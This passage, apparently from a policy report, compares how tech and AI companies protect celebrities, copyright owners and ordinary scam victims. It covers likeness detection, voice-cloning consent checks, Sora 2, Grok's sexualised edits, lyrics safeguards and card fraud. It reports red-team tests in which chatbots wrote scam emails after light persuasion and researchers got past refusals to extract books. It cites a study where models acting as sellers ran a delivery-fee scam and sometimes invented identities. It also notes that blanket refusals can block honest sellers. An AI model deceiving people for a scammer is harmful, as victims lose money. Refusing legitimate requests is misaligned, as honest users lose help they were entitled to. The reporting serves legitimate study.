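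Some governments also put public figures first. Singapore requires face recognition to stop scammers from impersonating public figures, and in December 2025 its home affairs ministry told Horwitz that it would broaden this and other verification measures. In 2024, Singapore's police reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. Where the law favours public figures, a company may treat them better because of liability. The law may favour them because of their influence, or because of the damage that fake ministers and celebrities do.

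Meta drew a similar distinction in its anti-scam announcement of March 2026. For celebrities and brands, it described AI that looks for fake fan comments, misleading biographies and false claims of a connection to someone famous. For everyone else, it announced more warnings, PPC Land reports. One that Meta was still testing alerts Facebook users to suspicious friend requests, such as those from accounts with few mutual friends. The warning may protect the user from a scam, but it doesn't remove the fake account. It also wouldn't have helped Lavery, who was already friends with the recruiter.

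### Who could use YouTube's tool, and when

YouTube developed likeness detection with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and announced the partnership in December 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, traces how access widened:

| When | Who could enrol |
|---|---|
| Pilot from 2025 | Celebrities and leading creators, such as MrBeast |
| October 2025 | The first members of the Partner Program, who earn money from their channels |
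| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers represented by talent agencies and management companies |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 and over |

When YouTube's deepfake detection tool launched, creators needed at least 1,000 followers and a minimum number of views or hours watched to join the Partner Program, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. Entertainers didn't need a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). YouTube wouldn't say which politicians were in the March pilot and declined to answer when Axios asked specifically about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

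YouTube offered likeness detection first to people with agents and people who bring it revenue, and last to the general public. This is roughly the order we would expect if more powerful complainants got better protection. But companies often test new software on a small group, and it makes sense to start with the people deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) target most. YouTube also opened the tool to nearly all adults about seven months after launching it for Partner Program members, while Content ID remains closed to most copyright owners after almost 20 years.

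YouTube counts virtually any eligible user as a creator, so a dentist who has never posted a video can probably enrol in its deepfake detection tool (Android Authority, *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself*, 2026). The tool is free but isn't available in every country. In December 2026, YouTube also began letting people sign up through its mobile app (Bell, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*, 2026).

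Ordinary people are still likely to get less out of the tool. YouTube scans each video only once, when somebody uploads it, so if a dentist enrols after hearing about a fake, the tool won't find that video, though she can still report it by hand. A celebrity expects fakes and has staff who can enrol her and check the matches. Few dentists would hand over an identity document and a face scan to guard against something that may never happen.

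Since August 2026, a match to an enrolled person's likeness can also become a "likeness claim," which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing, for example, that the person consented or that the video is satire. YouTube lists these claims alongside Content ID claims. It built the system even though a blocked video earns no advertising income, while most copyright claims bring YouTube direct revenue.

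YouTube introduced likeness detection without much legal pressure. Courts in California have held that Section 230 protects platforms from state-law claims by people whom scammers impersonate. In April 2025 YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's face and voice. The company may have been preparing for such a law or trying to keep its creators happy. In *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (Axios, 2025), YouTube executive Amjad Hanif described the tool as part of the company's job of protecting creators, who could already report fakes one at a time. Either motive would lead YouTube to serve well-known people first.

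### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software turns a short recording of someone's voice into a copy that can read any text aloud. Companies sell it for narration and audio editing, but scammers use it to impersonate politicians or relatives in distress. The seller can check for the speaker's consent before the software creates the clone.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a March 2025 test of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The nonprofit's researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, as a stranger might. They also read the companies' privacy policies and asked about safeguards, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

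Four of the six products (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. They only asked users to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, for example, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that neither company's safeguards were foolproof. The test did not measure how many scammers used these products.

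ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it used "No-Go Voice" technology, which blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. In this test, the safeguard for a Consumer Reports employee's voice was a tick-box. ElevenLabs had reason to worry about imitations of politicians, because its name had come up in reports about a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told people to skip New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

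A list of hundreds is much shorter than the list of 500,000 people in Meta's system, so it presumably leaves out most mayors and local newsreaders. Fame did not protect people across the industry either. Michigan Public (2024) describes an earlier test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American nonprofit, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. The group concluded that the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections."

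The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a later test of Speechify. Testers cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure who hadn't licensed their voice to the company, and they report that the product had no safeguards for either. They had the cloned voices read scripts based on known scams, including a call from a tax official and a plea for bail money from a grandchild. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire robocall.

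The federation was building a case against Speechify, and two voices are a small sample, but the result fits poorly with the explanation based on complainants' power. Speechify pays celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow for the use of their voices, so it knew that famous voices were valuable and that their owners expected to be asked. If the federation is right, the company still didn't check other recordings.

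Singers, who have the backing of record companies, got their own tool on December 4, 2026, when YouTube began offering artists and their representatives software that finds AI imitations of their singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Diab calls the music industry one of YouTube's biggest partners and compares the tool to Content ID. For other people, YouTube had planned to add speaking voices later in 2026, mainly to make its face matching more accurate (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*).

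### Other reasons to protect famous people first

Famous faces are more useful to scammers because strangers recognise them. Suppose scammers use each of 1,000 celebrities in 500 ads a year, but only one in every 1,000 ordinary people, in a single ad. Enrolling the celebrities would help a company catch as many as 500,000 ads, while enrolling 1,000 ordinary people would help it catch one. A company that wants to prevent as much fraud as possible should therefore start with the celebrities, even if it doesn't care who complains.

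This argument is weaker for scams aimed at friends and relatives. A fake message from a colleague may reach only a few hundred people, but they have more reason to believe it than a stranger's ad. The scammer who hijacked the recruiter's account cheated at least five people who knew her.

Searching for everybody's face would also produce more errors. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. Comparing a face with 500,000 templates would carry about a 5% chance of a false match, while comparing it with 3 billion would produce about 300 false matches on average. A company could reduce the number of false matches by checking only faces in suspicious ads, as Meta does, but a short list of famous people is still much easier to search accurately.

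Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Meta shut down an earlier face recognition system on Facebook in 2021 after objections from regulators and the public. Its celebrity trial left out Britain and several other large jurisdictions because Meta didn't have regulatory clearance there. When Meta brought the system to Britain and the European Union in 2025, public figures had to opt in. Enrolling every user automatically would mean collecting face data on billions of people, most of whom will never need the protection, and many of them would reasonably object.

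YouTube's tool shows that a company can offer face matching to ordinary adults who consent. Meta has also used face matching, with consent, on the video selfies that ordinary users submit to recover their accounts. Privacy law therefore gives companies a good reason not to enrol everyone automatically, but less reason to turn away people who volunteer.

Several other protections don't require a large database of faces or voices. If someone reports an impostor and names the real person, the company has to check one identity instead of billions. A voice-cloning company can ask the speaker to record a consent statement and compare it with the uploaded sample. Advertiser verification works whether or not the person shown in the ad is famous.

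The technical and privacy arguments therefore explain fairly convincingly why companies began face matching with celebrities. They explain much less well why Meta ignored valid reports or why four companies accepted a ticked box as proof of consent. Cost is probably a bigger reason for those failures, since reading reports takes staff and a consent check may put off paying customers. Ordinary victims have little power to make a company bear those costs.

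A business that isn't famous can sometimes buy better treatment, because Meta's paid verification service includes protection against impersonation. Horwitz doesn't report how well the protection works, but if it works at all, Meta has a way to protect customers who aren't celebrities.

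## Which safeguards generative AI products received

Generative AI products, such as chatbots and video generators, make material at a user's request, whereas Facebook and YouTube mostly carry material that other people made. The company behind a generative AI product can therefore stop a copied lyric or a scam email before it exists. Most of these products are only a few years old, so it is fairly easy to date the complaints about them and what the companies did next.

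### Where a safeguard can sit

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual sequence of safeguards to Reuters (2025). Filters check a request before it reaches the model. The model then answers or refuses, depending on how the company trained it, and more filters check the answer before the user sees it. The company can also act earlier, by keeping material out of the training data, or later, by looking for misuse and closing accounts.

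| Safeguard | Lyrics and books | Scam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of the training data | Works if the company finds every copy, but other websites quote popular works | Little use, since a model that can write honest letters can write dishonest ones |
| Training the model to refuse | Works if the request makes the copying obvious | Works if the user admits the purpose |
| Filter on the request | Can look for titles and names | Often can't tell a scammer from a charity |
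| Filter on the output | Can compare the answer with a stored library | Has no original to compare with |
| Watching accounts | Less important | Can reveal a pattern, such as hundreds of similar messages |

An output filter for lyrics can work much like Content ID, because twenty matching lines are almost never a coincidence. Scam messages are harder to filter because the same text could be legitimate if a real organization sent it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote an email for Reuters inviting older people to learn about a fictitious charity offering companionship to the elderly.

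Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a fundraising email, and 10 of them are scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly stops 5% of everyone else would block 9 scams and about 500 honest emails. Some uses, such as translation, are even harder to filter. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there, partly to translate.

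Film characters are harder to detect automatically than lyrics but easier than scams. A new picture of SpongeBob may not exactly match any existing one, but software can learn to recognise him, and most users who want him will type his name.

### Sora 2's rules for characters and people

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Film studios had to ask the company to leave their characters out, while recognisable public figures would appear only if they had agreed (Babu, 2025, *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*). OpenAI had begun telling studios and talent agencies about this policy about a week before the release. Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI's Sora promises unprecedented realism in AI-generated videos* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon: "Our general approach has been to treat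 likeness and copyright distinctly."

The liability explanation predicts the opposite, since copyright owners usually have the stronger legal rights. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits."

OpenAI restricted music more than cartoon characters. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that Sora blocked attempts to make music imitating living artists or existing works. Songs and cartoon characters have the same legal protection. Lawsuits don't seem to explain the difference either, since record labels had sued two AI music companies in 2024 and Disney and Universal had sued an AI image company in June 2025. The most likely reason is that users wanted the characters. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that Sam Altman,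 OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that owners might benefit from "interactive fan fiction." That would fit the revenue explanation, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

Users immediately made Sora 2 videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. On October 3, three days after the launch, Altman promised owners "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the rule for real people, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement*. The studios' trade group replied on October 6, in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios'. By October 20, OpenAI had said it would block well-known characters from Sora's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the new policy, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025).

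The stricter rule for real people didn't always work. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he told his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, Cranston, the union and the main talent agencies announced that OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards. The union said OpenAI had apologised, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

Users also made videos of dead celebrities. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained about disrespectful ones, and OpenAI agreed in mid-October to take them down. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on such videos only after an outcry from families' estates and the union. Robin Williams' daughter, Zelda, had been asking his fans to stop sending her their videos.

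Private individuals had a protection that was easy for OpenAI to provide. A video generator can usually show someone who isn't well known only if a user supplies a picture of them. Documents describing the launch version indicated that users couldn't upload photos, though they could add their own face after an identity check.

Disney later agreed to license its characters for Sora. The licensed videos were due in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. But OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on April 26. The closure also ended the Disney deal. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to save computing power and concentrate on other products, so the closure is little evidence about safeguards. Campaigners complained that people harmed by Sora videos were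 left without redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, on June 11, 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it on September 5, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Fostering Responsible Innovation*. Disney and Universal alleged that Midjourney already had filters against nudity and violence, so it could have blocked their characters too. Midjourney argued that training on their work was fair use.

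Revenue might explain why Midjourney left the characters unprotected, since its customers pay for pictures and many presumably want famous characters. If the allegation about the filters is right, technical difficulty doesn't explain it. The threat of damages evidently didn't change the company's policy before the studios sued.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, conceded sooner. The studios' trade group objected to ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, on the day it launched in February 2026 and sent a formal demand eight days later. The group reports that ByteDance then added safeguards, but gives no date or measure of how well they work.

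### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI made the opposite choice to OpenAI about private people's photos. In late December 2025, X, the social network it owned, made it easy for users to alter other people's posted pictures with Grok. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the pictures showed children. Many of the women were private individuals whose only mistake was to have posted a photo.

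On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but X was now charging for the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reporters who tested Grok after this change could still sometimes get such images. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

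xAI could therefore add a filter within weeks, and it could probably have done so before the launch. The women's complaints alone didn't produce it, or at least not until governments were threatening fines and blocking the service.

The United States already had a law on such images, but its rules for platforms had not yet taken effect. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, allows criminal charges against anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of a real person without consent, even if AI made the image. It also requires platforms to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to set up their complaint systems, so these duties began four months after the Grok scandal.

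The Act gives victims something like a copyright notice, with a firmer deadline than Section 512, which requires platforms to remove material "expeditiously". It is weaker than copyright law in other ways. The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. The Act also covers publishing images but not generating them, and it applies only to images that show nudity or sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini may well fall outside it.

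### The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic

Concord, Universal and ABKCO, three music publishers, sued Anthropic on October 18, 2023, because its chatbot, Claude, reproduced their song lyrics. They asked the court to order the company to prevent this while the case continued. Both sides settled that part of the dispute in a *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), filed on January 2, 2025. Anthropic agreed to three things:

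- It would keep the lyrics safeguards it already had and apply similar ones to the requests and answers of future models.
- It could change the safeguards, as long as they didn't become materially less effective.
- If the publishers reported that lyrics were getting through, it would investigate and explain in writing what it would do, or state plainly that it would do nothing.

The publishers could still go back to the judge if they didn't like the answer. Tech Policy Press' *What Anthropic's Deal with Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do* calls the deal a temporary truce that kept the judge from imposing an order of her own. The deal left open whether Anthropic could train on lyrics. In March 2025, the judge refused to block such training during the case, finding that money could make up for any harm.

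Anthropic had some safeguards in place before the agreement. In August 2024, within ten months of the lawsuit, the publishers asked the court to make it "maintain its already-implemented guardrails." The publishers say Anthropic added them only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). If so, the threat of liability led Anthropic to add them without a judgment. But this is only the publishers' account, and Anthropic might have added them anyway as Claude gained users.

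In October 2025 the judge let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic had contributed to its users' infringement, partly because its safeguards had alerted it to lyrics in Claude's answers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A company that hadn't looked for infringement would have been harder to accuse of knowing about it. Prodigy faced the same problem before Section 230, when moderating users' posts exposed it to liability.

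The publishers filed a second, much larger suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. It mainly concerns the alleged downloading of pirated lyrics. The publishers are seeking more than $3 billion, about the maximum statutory damages for 20,000 works.

### Do models still reproduce books and lyrics?

The best evidence that lyrics safeguards work comes from the music publishers' second suit against Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that Anthropic pointed out in August 2026 that the suit covers about 21,000 works and doesn't quote a single infringing answer from Claude. The publishers insist that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. They have a strong reason to include an example if they can easily get one, so its absence suggests that newer models reproduce lyrics less often. Law360's *Anthropic And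 CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 the judge dismissed claims in that suit but let the publishers try again.

Books have done worse. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact passages. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

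| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to defeat a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to go on |

Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Companies have since replaced all four models.

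Google already runs Content ID and has scanned millions of books, so it had the experience and the texts to build a similar filter for Gemini. Given the Gemini result, it either didn't build one or built one that didn't work. The researchers told all four companies about the problem on September 9, 2025. Three months later, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Refusals are also a fragile protection, because the model still contains the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that harmless-looking extra training can make models reproduce long passages word for word when they normally wouldn't. A filter that checks the output against the book doesn't have this weakness.

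### Will chatbots write scam messages?

Reuters reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) to write emails designed to cheat older people. Grok wrote one on request. The other five mostly refused when the fraudulent purpose was obvious, but all of them produced scam emails after little persuasion. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok, for example, rejected a request for an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then fulfilled the same request a few minutes later.

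Four of the six products also impersonated institutions, writing fake tax demands from the Internal Revenue Service and fake security alerts from large banks. A filter can detect a bank's name as easily as a song title, but the name doesn't show that an alert is fake, because banks send real alerts too.

The reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested such emails by sending nine of them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link. The reporters had picked the most convincing of several dozen emails, as a criminal might, so the click rate is a poor guide to how persuasive the average one would be. They also didn't design the test to compare the chatbots.

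Scam emails do more damage when they are tailored to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 people in which software collected public information about each person and used it to write them a personal message. These messages drew clicks from 54% of people, the same as messages written by human experts, while ordinary junk emails drew clicks from 12%. The language models used dated from 2024 and are much weaker than today's.

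The problem persists in newer models. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current ones in a common marketplace scam, where a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, and a second copy of it played the buyer. The test was not an exact repeat of the Reuters one.

| Model | Buyer paid in advance | Model refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
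|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 0 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 89 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 55 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

(In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides settled nothing.)

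The buyer, an AI that Squire had instructed to want the furniture, paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. The fee was up to $70, and the computing cost was about 2.5 cents per payment. Real buyers might be harder or easier to fool, so the results are better evidence of what the models will do for a seller than of how often people would pay. When a suspicious buyer asked who the seller was, some models made up a name and phone number.

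Squire's instructions to the seller never called the arrangement a scam, and an honest person might also charge for delivery, so some of the failures are forgivable. But in 472 conversations, the model's own reasoning or messages identified a possible scam, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them.

Grok's record is surprising because an earlier version wrote a scam for Reuters on request. The two tests were different, so they can't establish how much xAI improved the model, but the result shows that a company can make a model refuse this scam every time. The refusals may also affect honest sellers, since a model that refuses to help anyone who charges for delivering a free sofa will refuse them too. Squire's refusal count doesn't measure this.

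AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid such refusals. "Whoever has the least restrictive policies, that's an advantage for getting traffic," Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Reuters. The same incentive applies to copyright, as Sora showed, but owners of characters and songs can make a permissive policy expensive.

### Who got a response, and how fast

| Who complained | Product | What the company did | When |
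|---|---|---|---|
| Film studios | Sora 2 | Promised more control over characters | 3 days after launch |
| King's estate | Sora 2 | Agreed to take videos down | About 2 weeks after launch |
| Cranston, his union and agencies | Sora 2 | Apologised and promised stronger safeguards | 20 days after launch |
| Women in altered photos | Grok on X | Limited the tool, then announced a block | About 2 and 3 weeks after the feature appeared |
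| Music publishers | Claude | Added lyrics safeguards | Within 10 months of the lawsuit |
| Researchers who extracted books | Four chatbots | Left some systems open to the same procedure | 3 months after the warning |

The table doesn't show a simple ranking by power. The studios got the quickest answer, but it was only a promise. The women on X waited about as long as Cranston did, but they needed help from several governments, while he needed a union and some agents. Large music publishers waited far longer than either, perhaps because AI companies were less used to such complaints in 2023, or because lyrics in a chat window embarrass a company less than fake videos do.

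Scam victims don't appear in the table because there has been no comparable complaint to date. The closest case is Google's response to Reuters, whose reporters told the company that Gemini had helped with a scam email. Google retrained the model but wouldn't describe the changes. It acted after a news agency questioned it, which most people who receive a scam email have no way to do.

### Who is liable for what a model makes?

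The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) that *Cox v. Sony*, which limited companies' liability for their users' infringement, also helps AI developers. The October 2025 ruling against Anthropic rested partly on what the company knew, which is no longer enough to establish liability, so the claim against it now looks much weaker. AI companies may also benefit because a safeguard that detects infringement is less likely to count against them.

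But *Cox* doesn't settle who makes the copy when a user asks for a song and the company's model writes it out. If the user does, *Cox* applies and the company is probably safe unless it encouraged infringement. If the company does, it is a direct infringer and can be liable even if it didn't know about or intend the infringement. The music publishers argue that Anthropic is a direct infringer. The judge heard the argument on October 21, 2026, and hadn't ruled when PayAuthors described the hearing three days later. BMG, another music company, makes a similar claim, and Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the part about newer Claude models (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim*, 2026). The hearing on that request is set for February 2027.

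After the ruling on Meta's AI ad tools, a scam victim could argue that Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's words because they are the company's own. Winning would still be difficult, because the victim would probably have to prove that the company was careless or knew about the fraud, while a copyright owner mainly has to show that the model copied the work. US laws on AI-assisted fraud also generally target the scammer.

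A fraud victim would also have to know whom to sue. A songwriter can ask a chatbot for her own lyrics and save the answer, but a man who clicks on an email from a fake charity usually can't find out whether a chatbot wrote it, or which one.

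## How other harms compare and how much technical difficulty explains

Fraud is harder to detect than a copied song. That could explain most of the gap in enforcement, unless companies do well against other harms that are just as hard to detect. Card fraud, email spam and requests for weapons advice are useful comparisons because software has no library of originals to check them against. Child abuse images and counterfeit goods are also useful comparisons because software can match many of them, but the people they harm have very different amounts of power.

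### Why fraud is hard to detect

Software can recognise a copied recording without knowing anything about the person who uploaded it, but whether an ad is fraudulent depends on what the advertiser does later. An ad for concert tickets can have the same words and pictures whether or not the tickets exist. The buyer finds out only after paying, and the platform often can't see the payment.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* separates two kinds of scam in which victims send the money themselves. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder, but a criminal substitutes different account details. In a dishonest-payee scam, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but for an investment or a sofa that doesn't exist. Banks can catch some redirection scams by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account, but that check doesn't help when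 the names match and the account holder is dishonest.

| | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection scams | £139 million | Down about 13% |
| Dishonest-payee scams | £437 million | Up 35% |

The same banks handle both kinds, and Britain's refund rule covers both, so much of the difference is probably technical. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 figures include older scams that victims were slow to report, but UK Finance thinks late reporting can't explain the whole rise.

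Fraudsters also adapt to new security checks. When British banks began sending one-time passcodes to confirm online card payments, criminals started tricking customers into revealing them. Criminals also use deepfakes and invented identities to pass the checks for opening an account, so a banned scammer can return under another name. But Meta's staff had found that a new account is a warning sign, so the company could have checked new accounts closely without troubling established customers.

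Platforms also have too few confirmed fraud cases to train their software on. A cardholder who disputes a payment tells the bank which payment was fraudulent, and the bank can train its software on it. A platform often never hears that somebody lost money through an ad. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, and detection of fraudulent ads rose by 30%. But platforms create part of this shortage themselves. Each valid scam report that Meta ignored was a confirmed example it could have used to train its software.

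### The 146 scams from Singapore

Some scams stay up because the platform decides that they break no written rule. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 scams, and Meta decided that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer fashion brand, as well as the fake concert tickets and technology jobs described earlier, according to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint.

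Writing a good rule is sometimes difficult. A ban on ads offering 80% discounts, for example, would also block honest clearance sales. A rule against fake job ads would be much easier to write, since Meta could ask advertisers to prove a connection with the company named in the ad. Detection can't have been the obstacle in any of these cases, because the police had already detected the fraud. Meta could have adopted a rule that let it remove an ad after receiving credible evidence of fraud, whatever the ad's wording.

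A platform has reasons not to remove everything the police want removed, especially in countries where the police pursue the government's critics. The police also chose the examples behind the 23% figure, and may have picked ones that Meta's systems had already let through, so the figure isn't an estimate for scams in general.

### Rare harms and false alarms

When a harm is rare, most of the items flagged by a seemingly accurate classifier can be harmless. Suppose the same software catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows its results for a million items of each kind.

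| | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, if 4% are scams | 40,000 | 36,000 | 9,600 | 79% |
| Card payments, if 0.2% are fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Chatbot requests, if 0.001% seek help with a weapon | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The 4% is roughly the share of revenue that Meta's staff attributed to higher-risk scam ads. The 0.2% combines the card fraud that British issuers stopped with the fraud they missed, as a share of spending. The figure for weapons is invented.

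Scam ads are the easiest of the three to detect by this measure, so rarity is a poor excuse for missing them. The comparison is rough because it uses a share of revenue to estimate a share of ads. But even if scams were a tenth as common as the table assumes, they would still be more common than card fraud.

A bank could accept fraud flags that are right only 15% of the time because its first response can be mild. It texts the customer or asks for a code, which takes an honest customer a minute. The same error rate would be intolerable if every flag closed an account. The number of false alarms a company can accept therefore depends on how it responds to flags. A platform can also respond mildly, such as by holding an ad until the advertiser proves its identity.

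### Card fraud and who pays for it

A thief with a stolen card number can buy the same things from the same shops as the card's owner. Card fraud has no reference copy to match against, and thieves adapt, so it shares most of the features that make scam ads hard to detect.

The law is very different, though. Since 1970 the U.S. Code has required credit card issuers to prove that a customer is liable if they want to charge the customer for disputed spending. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a customer owes at most $50 when somebody else uses the card without permission, and nothing if the thief used only the card number. The issuer must investigate before it makes the customer pay, and it can't reject a claim just because the customer didn't go to the police.

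If a thief spends $2,000, the customer therefore loses at most $50, and the issuer or the shop bears the rest. In the threshold calculation from economic theory, most of the victim's loss becomes part of *H*, the company's own cost of letting a fraudster through.

Card issuers adopted automated scoring early. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* says that Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments as they happen, came out in 1992. When its makers were preparing it for the year 2000, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. FICO's *Infographic* reports that losses on US credit cards fell from 18 cents per $100 of spending in 1992 to 5.2 cents in 2012. FICO sells Falcon and has an interest in crediting it for the drop, but it acknowledges that many other things contributed.

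Loss rates from card fraud remain low. Worldwide, losses were 6.4 cents per $100 in 2024, slightly less than the year before, according to Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*. In Britain the rate fell from about 8.4p per £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. British issuers stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and missed £595 million, so by their own count they caught 69% of it by value. No platform publishes such a figure for scams. Issuers can calculate one because customers who want their money back report the fraud that wasn't stopped.

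### Why America has more card fraud than Europe

Liability alone doesn't explain the record on cards. If protecting cardholders were enough, the United States should have very little fraud, but it accounted for nearly 42% of the world's card fraud losses in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Nilson in the news* (2026). Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, compares fraud on cards that people use in person:

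| Cards used in person, 2023 | Fraud per $100 of spending |
|---|---|
| US debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 14.2 cents |
| US debit cards on networks such as Star and Pulse | 5.1 cents |
| Cards in Australia | 1.0 cent |
| Cards in the European Economic Area | 0.7 cents |

One possible reason is that American issuers have less incentive to stop fraud because they share the losses with shops. On networks such as Star and Pulse, shops' fraud losses on remote debit card purchases rose from 5.4 to 12.8 cents per $100 between 2021 and 2023, while issuers' losses rose by only 2.5 cents.

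European law has also required payment companies to use strong customer authentication since 2020, which means at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement doesn't apply. Payments abroad are probably riskier anyway, so authentication may account for only part of that gap.

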